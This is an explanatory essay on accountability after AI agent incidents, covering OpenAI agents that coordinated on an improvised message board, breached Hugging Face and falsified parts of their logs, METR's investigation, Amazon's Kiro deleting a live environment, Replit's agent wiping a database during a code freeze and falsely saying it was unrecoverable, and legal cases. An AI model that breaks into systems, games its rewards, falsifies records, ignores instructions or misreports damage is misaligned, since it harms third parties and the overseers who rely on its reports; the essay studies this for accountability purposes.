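OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A selection like this overrepresents agents that attacked. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and totalled about 1,300 transcripts. To test their coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well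 over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although small pieces of most transcripts were missing.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, since a single one often ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first analysis had been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.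 METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

This weakness affects the percentages for motives more than the finding about the false belief about the scorer. The percentages depend heavily on the AI's labels, whereas the investigators could read the messages relevant to the false belief themselves, and OpenAI reports the same belief.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. But OpenAI maintains in its technical report that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

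The investigators could not run the main model either, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it even from its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most informative experiment, which would be to repeat the exercises in a sealed environment and tell half the agents that only the flag counted. If the false belief drove the attack, those agents should submit their flags and stop. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so somebody could still run this experiment.

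METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore examine the assigned purpose and the pursued goal, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the trained objective.

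### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. It still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". OpenAI's accompanying summary differs slightly, calling this "a primary driver" of the incident but adding that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents working on Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

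Part of the difference may lie in the word "solution", which can mean either the flag or a genuine attack on the target that produces the flag. An agent with an impossible task could have the flag and still be searching for a genuine attack. On that reading, OpenAI's original explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. Public commitment, as Weick describes it, may also have influenced the wording, because OpenAI had been on record with its original explanation for five weeks, but nothing in the documents shows that it did.

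The right fix depends on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hiding the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Telling the agents how the scorer really worked would have corrected the false belief behind the attack, and might well have prevented it. But the agents would still have been willing to cheat. They would probably have submitted their flags, and OpenAI would have recorded excellent results from models that had cheated.

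OpenAI traces that willingness to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time. Its tools could not do this, so it took control of parts of its environment it was not supposed to touch. OpenAI says that the training process rewarded this kind of behaviour, which became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model. The agents were trained to achieve a result, and they sometimes earned the reward in ways nobody wanted.

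Impossible tasks made this worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), yet these exercises made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up there. The message board may also have resulted from training. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to channels they improvised. That is plausible, but outsiders have not been able to check it.

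### The warnings in May, June and July

The agents had used improvised message boards before. In late May an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using one and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but those on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

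On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought down the internal software service that hosted the board. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, closed the known routes and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not realise that the board existed or understand why communication between agents was important. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the following day.

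Like the ROME team, the July responders treated the problem as an ordinary security incident. They asked how the agents had got in and shut that route, which is the right response to a known weakness. But thousands of agents still faced tasks they could not complete, and training had rewarded them for finding ways round obstacles. Anyone who had asked why agents in a test were taking over a software service would have had reason to expect them to look for another way as soon as the tests restarted. This is easier to see in hindsight, but the agents were writing down their reasons at the time, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests.

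OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also tightened the isolation of its test environments, and it is training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

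OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim warrants caution because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one. An alert may also not be enough, since people received one in June, found the message board and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule seems the more important change because uncertainty now leads to a pause. Better isolation also helps and, like the cap on refunds, works regardless of the agents' purposes.

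### Who answered to whom

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out and had nobody to question. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not compare stolen credentials until 20 July, when they realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

As the victim of the attack, Hugging Face had an obvious claim to an explanation. It was also working with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, contributed a friendly quotation to OpenAI's announcement. Within days he asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide computing resources worth $100 million for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. At the end of July Fortune (2026)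 compared the 23-page report that Hugging Face had just published with OpenAI's seven-bullet update. But Hugging Face could see mainly what the agents did on its own systems, and only OpenAI had the records that might show why they did it.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the attack on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. He asked 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had investigated extensively and published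 a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hawley's charge of recklessness concerns OpenAI's decision to restart the tests, so it does not depend on what the agents wanted. Baum and colleagues' idea of strict answerability fits this charge well. OpenAI cannot reply that nobody directed the agents to attack, because the question is why OpenAI let them run again.

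The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, appeared, so senators could question an outside investigator about the agents but not the head of the company that had deployed them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley's argument that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

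OpenAI may find it harder to refuse a court. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The security expert Marcus Hutchins had already raised a likely difficulty for such a case in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He said that hacking law is concerned with people who knowingly break in, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The agents' chains of thought contain plenty of evidence that they recognised the access as unauthorised. That is separate from what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which the warnings in May, June and July bear on more directly.

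### The case for outside investigators

METR had already proposed that, after an incident of this kind, independent researchers should investigate how agents are inclined to behave. Six of the seven questions it agreed on with OpenAI correspond to questions in that proposal. METR argues that outsiders should be involved early and considers the access it received an excellent precedent.

Its own report supports the idea fairly strongly. The investigators used OpenAI's records and reached a different view of the agents' main motive than OpenAI had published. They also got better data by telling OpenAI what was missing. They could not have done either if they had worked only from what OpenAI chose to publish.

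The terms of METR's access are easier to criticise. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the public report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, while METR's private report to the company contained over a hundred, so readers must rely on paraphrases for some of the evidence. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the public report.

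That assurance does not fully answer Hawley's complaint about redactions, because a detail that is unimportant for METR's seven questions can still matter to a senator. For instance, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR had agreed not to investigate the training, so it could reach its conclusions without publishing that context, but anyone asking why the model was so ready to cheat would want to read it.

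METR says it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. An auditor who hopes to be rehired is in a similar position. METR was also not quite a forum by Bovens's definition, because it had no right to demand an account and could ask only what OpenAI had agreed to answer.

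If companies were legally required to admit investigators, the investigators would not need an invitation. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* notes that OpenAI itself has called for mandatory national rules that include independent assessments and incident reporting. Under compulsion, researchers who spoke freely to METR might say much less to an official, with a lawyer beside them. But a legal requirement would let someone other than OpenAI choose the questions, starting with how the main model learned to behave as it did.

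## Amazon's and Replit's explanations of destructive coding agents

A coding agent writes and runs software for its user, so it can usually delete things too. In 2025 an agent at Amazon and another at the software company Replit each destroyed something people needed. Amazon blamed the user, while Replit apologised and changed its product. Neither company publicly explained why its agent chose to delete anything.

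### Amazon blames the permissions

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December, engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, make some changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", the computing set-up a system runs on. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their AWS spending.

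Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes, but those in this case did not. Several employees said this was the second recent disruption centred on an Amazon AI tool. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a public reply, Amazon attributed the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company has since trained staff and required peer review for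 access to live production systems.

The two sides also disagree about the earlier incident. Amazon told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error, but in its public reply it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the earlier incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, though Amazon does not mention that possibility in its reply.

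A similar dispute arose in March over outages at Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes a briefing note in which Amazon staff listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon also denied that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

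The deletion may have corrected a mistake, or it may have removed an awkward explanation before anyone could discuss it. Schildt and colleagues' point about managers keeping a rival interpretation off the agenda applies only in the second case. Either way, an auditor would want to see both versions of the note and ask who changed it.

### What the permissions leave unexplained

The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it at any time. Amazon calls AI's involvement a coincidence. Gizmodo objects that an AI agent made the error, even though a person could have made it too.

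Amazon could test its claim by having Kiro and a group of engineers repair the same fault in a copy of the system, with the same permissions, and counting how often each deletes the environment. The company says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but its statement includes no figures.

Several explanations fit the little that Amazon and its employees have said. Kiro may have treated a rebuild as the surest way to clear a fault, which is often sensible on a test system but harmful on a live one. In that case, it would need training or instructions that take account of downtime. Kiro may instead have mistaken the live system for a test system, which would call for clearer labels on live systems. Or the engineer may have asked for something that implied a rebuild without realising how long the service would be down, in which case the engineer would need to give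 better instructions.

Peer review could help in all three cases if the reviewer sees what the agent plans to do before it acts. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, which may explain Kiro's choice. Customers have only the public reply, which does not mention the deletion.

### Replit blames its product

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. On the ninth day Replit's agent deleted his production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

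Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent told him he could not recover the data, but he restored it himself.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases, used for building and testing, from production databases. It also improved its tools for restoring data, gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation and started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

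Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. In the same post, he said that work to separate the databases had already begun, so the repair started before the inquiry finished. That was reasonable, because blocking an agent's access to the production database prevents it from deleting the data, whatever its reason for trying.

Replit's fixes had limits. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that Replit now automatically separated the databases, which developers had previously had to do by hand, and that the agent could not modify production data "under any circumstance". But according to Replit's documentation from July 2026, users with an older type of database still have to create the separate production database themselves when they publish an app. SaaStr also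 doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze, since the agent could still make changes whenever the user left that mode.

Unlike Kiro, Replit's agent gave a public explanation of its own behaviour. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports. It also rated the severity of the catastrophe 95 out of 100. SaaStr then adopted this explanation, writing that the agent "panicked" and ran destructive commands when its database queries came back empty.

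"Panicked" is a plausible account in Weick's sense. It makes the deletion easy to retell but is little help in predicting when the agent would do it again. A more useful account would be that the agent took the empty results to mean the database was broken and tried to rebuild it. Replit could check this by giving the agent empty results in some test runs and normal ones in others. If empty results made no difference, the panic story would be wrong. Even if they did make a difference, someone would still have to explain why eleven warnings had so little effect.

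The agent's false statement about recovery is similarly ambiguous. SaaStr describes it as deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to the documentation on restoring data. Providing that documentation should largely solve the problem if the agent was ignorant, but might not make it honest if it was trying to hide the damage. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim, which makes sense in either case.

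### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for when the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here the human protects the technology's reputation.

Amazon's account partly fits. Blaming "user error" directs attention to the engineer and away from Kiro, which Amazon wants to sell to other companies. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked their progress closely. An engineer under that pressure did not freely choose how much to rely on AI, though the weekly target did not require anyone to let an agent work unattended.

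But the fit depends on who "the user" is. The engineer let Kiro proceed, but someone else may have configured the role that gave the engineer such broad permissions, and others decided that AI tools should inherit them, so this is again the problem of many hands. Amazon did not name or publicly criticise the engineer, and it changed its own procedures afterwards. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding safeguards only after the incidents is hard to reconcile with a claim of simple user error. The objection is fair if "user" means the engineer alone, but much weaker if the term includes the company that set up the access.

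Amazon also has a good reply to the crumple zone argument. As Amazon told The Decoder, users configure which actions Kiro may take. Whoever permits an agent to delete a live system has real control over the outcome even if they cannot predict what the agent will do, because they only have to consider the worst it could do with that permission. This reply holds for anyone who knew what they were granting, but it is less convincing for an engineer whose permissions were broader than expected.

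The reply is strongest in a case that Nolan describes. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, devise and carry out changes to a website. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the agent erased the live site and its database instead of cleaning up duplicates. He recovered the data with help from AWS support and later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Claude Code has settings that make it ask before acting, and Grigorev said that he had removed the safety checks by letting it work from start to finish. He blamed himself, but he was not a crumple zone, because he had controlled both the set-up and the safety checks.

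Lemkin would have been one if Replit had called the deletion user error. He was the nearest human, he had repeatedly forbidden the action, and the platform gave him no way to enforce the freeze. Replit's spokesperson came fairly close to blaming him by saying developers had always been able to isolate the agent. Lemkin had not known he needed to isolate it, and many of Replit's customers have no technical training.

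### Matching accountability to control

Grote, Parker and Crowston argue in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Academy of Management Review, that AI is less risky when accountability matches control. Control enables people to prevent a bad outcome, and accountability motivates them to do it. Someone who is accountable for a system they don't control may want to prevent harm but be unable to, while a person who controls it without being accountable may look after only their own interests. Both problems can arise together when the person in control passes accountability to someone without control, which is close to what Elish describes.

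Grote and colleagues take their definition of accountability from Bovens. In their definition of control, people have control if they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. This definition is demanding, because the power to switch something off is not enough to meet it.

| Who | What they could influence | What they understood |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer using Kiro | Whether Kiro worked unattended and whether a colleague checked the change | Perhaps not how much Kiro could reach |
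| AWS management | Permissions and the rules for approval | Enough to see the risk, if the senior employee was right that it was foreseeable |
| Lemkin | The instructions, but not whether the agent obeyed them | He did not know that building and live use shared a database |
| Replit | The design of the whole platform | That customers had to separate the databases by hand |

On this evidence, AWS management and Replit had more control than the people closest to the agents and should bear more responsibility. Nobody listed in the table clearly understood why the agents acted as they did, so under the strict definition nobody had full control.

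The rule that people should answer only for what they control could let a company escape accountability by never finding out how its agent behaves. Baum and colleagues' strict answerability prevents this, because a deployer owes an explanation for deciding to put the agent to work, whatever it knew later. The rule is better used to justify giving more control to whoever must answer than to excuse those who have little. For instance, a contract can shift liability to the customer without giving the customer any more control.

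Grote and colleagues propose that developers and users negotiate these matters throughout a system's life and share information extensively. Replit and Lemkin did something like this after the deletion. If they had discussed beforehand which database the agent could reach, Lemkin would at least have known the risk. However, the paper is theoretical, and the studies supporting its first proposition are mostly about people in ordinary jobs. One of them found that accountability causes less stress when employees have more say over their work.

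### What practitioners want

The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* recognise the problem of borrowed permissions. An agent in a company usually runs with the access of whoever created it. One interviewee in healthcare described how someone who wasn't allowed to see patient records could reach them through an agent built by a colleague who was. Kiro similarly used an engineer's permissions.

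The study combines ten interviews with a survey of 370 executives who make decisions about AI governance. In the survey, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources. The researchers work for Credo AI, a company that sells governance software, and they thank its governance experts for insights that informed the findings. The figures are therefore better evidence of what potential customers say they want than of what prevents accidents.

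The researchers conclude that governance professionals care less about how a model thinks than about controlling what an agent does. Amazon's peer review and Replit's separate databases are both controls on an agent's actions. Such fixes can leave questions unanswered, as an older example from Grote and colleagues shows. When Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly solved the problem by blocking the label. Nobody outside Google could tell whether its developers had no better solution or had not been given the resources to find one.

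Even so, the interviewees wanted some evidence of reasoning. They often considered "decision traces", which include the chain of thought and the tools an agent called, more important than ordinary logs. A trace of the Kiro incident might show whether the agent had identified the system as live. But as Replit's "panicked" agent shows, a company should not treat an agent's description of its own motives as established fact.

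MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, produced with Boston Consulting Group, asked a panel of academics and practitioners the broader question of whether holding agents accountable requires new management approaches. About 69% agreed or strongly agreed, while 25% thought companies could adapt existing ones.

Jai Ganesh of Harman International argued that agents are autonomous and opaque, so companies have to define the agents' roles, including what they may decide and when they must escalate. MIT Sloan Management Review adds that human staff have such limits too, but theirs are implicit and rely on judgement, whereas an agent needs explicit rules. Ben Dias of the airline group IAG replied that managers routinely delegate to people they cannot fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results.

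The two incidents support Dias's argument about prevention. Companies had staff review one another's changes and kept test data apart from live data long before they had agents, and either practice might have prevented the damage. The incidents also weaken the case for explicit rules, since Lemkin's rule was about as explicit as a rule can be. He needed a barrier that worked even when the agent ignored him. But Dias's comparison of agents with staff no longer holds after an accident, as Lemkin found when he asked the agent for a reason and got a story about panic.

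### Naming an owner

Amit Shah of Instalily.ai, another sceptic on the MIT Sloan panel, suspects that calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable person. "True governance starts with a name, not a framework," he argues. Nearly all the interviewees in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted something similar, a register listing every agent a company has, who owns it, where it runs and whether it is active.

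When a register names a person responsible for each agent, the forum knows whom to question, and that person has a reason to ask awkward questions before the agent starts work. But a company can name junior staff who have no power to change anything, and so choose in advance who will take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

The owner of an agent like Kiro therefore needs the authority to see everything the agent can reach, remove access it does not need and require approval before it deletes anything. The owner must also be able to refuse a deployment, even when that makes an adoption target harder to meet. If a manager two levels up holds these powers, that manager's name should be in the register.

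Stopping the agent is a separate power. One interviewee asked where in a chain of agents the "kill switch" would be. A switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and an agent can finish deleting data before anyone reads an alert. The owner therefore also needs backups and a tested way to restore them. Lemkin nearly lost his data because his only information about whether he could recover it came from the agent.

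None of this requires the owner to know what the agent is trying to achieve. To explain an incident, though, the owner needs the agent's instructions, its decision trace, a record of its permissions and, ideally, a copy of the system as it was when the agent acted. With these, someone could rerun the task on the same version of the model, label the system as live in one run and as a test in another, and see whether the agent deletes it both times. Some of the interviewees' companies have thousands of agents, and one person can hardly do this for so many, so a company that wants owners to answer for their agents has to limit how many each person owns.

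## Quoine v B2C2 and the law on agents without intentions

A named owner gives a court somebody to question, but many legal rules also depend on what that person knew or intended. Those rules are hard to apply when a program does something that nobody at the company knows about until the next morning. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), two companies had left their trading to computers, and the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal asked what the programmer of one program had been thinking. That made sense because a person had written the rule that produced the trades, whereas an AI agent makes its own plan.

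### Thirteen trades at the wrong price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, keeping buy and sell orders open so that others had someone to trade with. Its market-making program, the Quoter, took prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English trading company, used a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely by himself. The program calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on Quoine's exchange. In case there were too few orders to calculate from, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04.

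On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled. The exchange's software then used the few that remained to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. One of the customers owned only about 13.5 bitcoin.

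Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, since filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms. B2C2 won its contract claim at trial and again, by a majority, on appeal.

### Why the court needed somebody's knowledge

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. If one party is wrong about a fundamental term of a contract and the other actually knows it, the contract is void. Singapore law also lets a court set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The doctrine exists to stop people from exploiting other people's errors, so the court had to establish what somebody at B2C2 knew or should have known.

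But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Two academic commentators had pointed out that, on a strict view, this would mean the doctrine could not apply to anyone who trades by algorithm. They also thought it unrealistic to ask whether a programmer who had already finished his work knew of a future mistake.

The majority looked to the programmer anyway. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop responses of its own. Its outputs could therefore be traced to the person who wrote the rules. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such people. They did not expect him to have foreseen this particular accident.

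The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The majority also considered anything he learnt afterwards, before the trades took place. If he had heard about the broken Quoter and left his program running, hoping to profit, B2C2 might well have lost.

Boonen had first set the fallback price at a very high number, then cut it to 50 and later to 10, for reasons the trial judge accepted as legitimate. He wanted the program to keep running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The judge found his programming opportunistic but not sinister, and could reach that view because the person who had chosen the price was there to explain it.

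The majority also rejected the defence for a reason unrelated to the programmer. They held that the customers had been mistaken only about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. They relied on an 1871 English case about oats, under which a buyer who wrongly believes that the oats on offer are old is generally bound by the sale, even if the seller knows he believes this, unless the age of the oats was part of the deal. The majority thought this reason might be enough to defeat the common-law defence, so their analysis of the programmer's knowledge was not strictly necessary to that part of the result.

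### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed that the customers had not made the usual kind of mistake about a term. But he thought the majority's question made relief almost impossible, since Boonen would have had to foresee the accident or believe that no genuine trade could ever happen at his price. Lord Mance would instead have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning what the computers had done. He found the answer in Boonen's e-mail to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, which reported a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the e-mail came too late to count. If anything, they took it as a sign that Boonen had not planned to exploit a mistake.

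Lord Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think the companies had agreed to accept whatever their programs did. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because B2C2 had recognised the error at once and nobody had suggested that reversing them would harm it or anyone else. Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind, since the result would have been the same if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter.

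The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without reviewing each deal, and that a court should not give them a final review they had not bargained for. This is a serious objection in a fast market. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance noted these sales but set them aside because B2C2 had not relied on them to resist cancellation.

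His test would be easier to apply to AI agents than the majority's, because it starts from the outcome and does not require an author whose mind a court can examine. But it suits only harms that a court can undo, which would include a mistaken payment but not a leak of private data.

### An agent that makes its own plan

The majority's reasoning depends on tracing what the program did to a person who chose it. In Quoine, that person was Boonen, who chose the figure of 10. The developer of an AI agent shapes how it tends to behave, and the deployer gives it a task, but neither chooses the steps it takes. The trial judge had anticipated this problem and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

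Authorship matters more here than strict determinism. A developer could hold constant the random element in how a language model picks its words, so that the same prompt always produced the same plan, but nobody would have written or read that plan.

Suppose a company tells a purchasing agent to buy office chairs cheaply. The agent finds a supplier that has listed a £200 chair at £2 and orders five hundred. It writes in its chain of thought that the price is probably an error, but no human at the company sees this. On the majority's approach, the supplier might be bound by the sale, because the agent's developer has never heard of the supplier and the company's staff didn't know about the error. A court could treat the agent's recognition of the error as the company's own knowledge, but it would then have to decide how far to trust the chain of thought. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay,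 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without requiring the system to become a legal person.

The later part of the majority's time window is easier to apply to autonomous agents. If the company learns that its agent keeps ordering mispriced goods and lets it continue, the company has the relevant knowledge, regardless of who made the plan.

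### A class at midnight

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than twenty members of the country's legal community how private law would deal with agents. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), works through a hypothetical case useful for comparing the alternatives.

Company Y uses another company's language model to provide a personal assistant that can operate a computer. In its terms, Y warns that the assistant may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. A user, Alice, gives the assistant access to a document that contains her contact and credit card details and is stored with a cloud provider, Z. She instructs the assistant to ask her before doing anything high-impact. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

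At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers, which prolongs the downtime and exposes the documents of other people, some of whom later lose money to identity theft. In its chain of thought, the agent recognised that this was a high-impact action and that it would normally consult Alice, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. Z had taken standard security precautions. Both Z and the people whose data leaked want compensation.

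Y is a developer because it built the agent. It also comes closest to being the deployer, although Alice set the task and gave the agent access to the document.

### Whose act was it?

Y might say that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada argued something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to honour the discount. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, it told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay.

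The argument would probably not help Y either. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that an influential restatement of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee was acting for his own purposes, but a company cannot make that argument about a tool. Nearly every American state has also adopted a law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no human reviewed it.

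But attribution fits the hack less well than the chatbot case. Moffatt relied on fare information on the airline's own website, whereas Z was not Y's customer. The person "using" the instrument might also be Alice, who was asleep and had told it to ask first. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, partly supports this reading by giving the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service. That would be harsh on Alice, who knew least about how the agent worked.

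Even if the hack counts as Y's act, the court still has to find that Y did something legally wrong. Dickinson Wright notes that American hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and nobody at Y knew about the hack. IMDA describes the same gap. When an agent follows its instructions, the law can look to the person who gave them, but if the agent departs from its instructions, there may be no human intention behind its actions.

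### Negligence and foreseeable harm

Negligence avoids that gap because it concerns whether a company took reasonable care. Z would have to show that Y owed Z a duty of care, that Y breached that duty, and that the breach caused a type of loss Y could reasonably have foreseen.

The duty is already in doubt because Y and Z have no direct relationship, and a duty to everyone whose servers an agent might reach would be close to a duty to the whole world. However, Y intends its assistant for large numbers of people, and companies that release software at scale are already expected to fix its security flaws.

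IMDA starts from what each party controlled to decide whether anyone breached a duty. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and disclosed how often it fails to ask for confirmation. Y could have tested whether the assistant resorted to illegal actions, and added safeguards if it did. The browser tool's supplier has a fairly good defence, because the tool correctly carried out the actions the model selected. Alice did about as much as a non-technical user could without staying up to watch the assistant.

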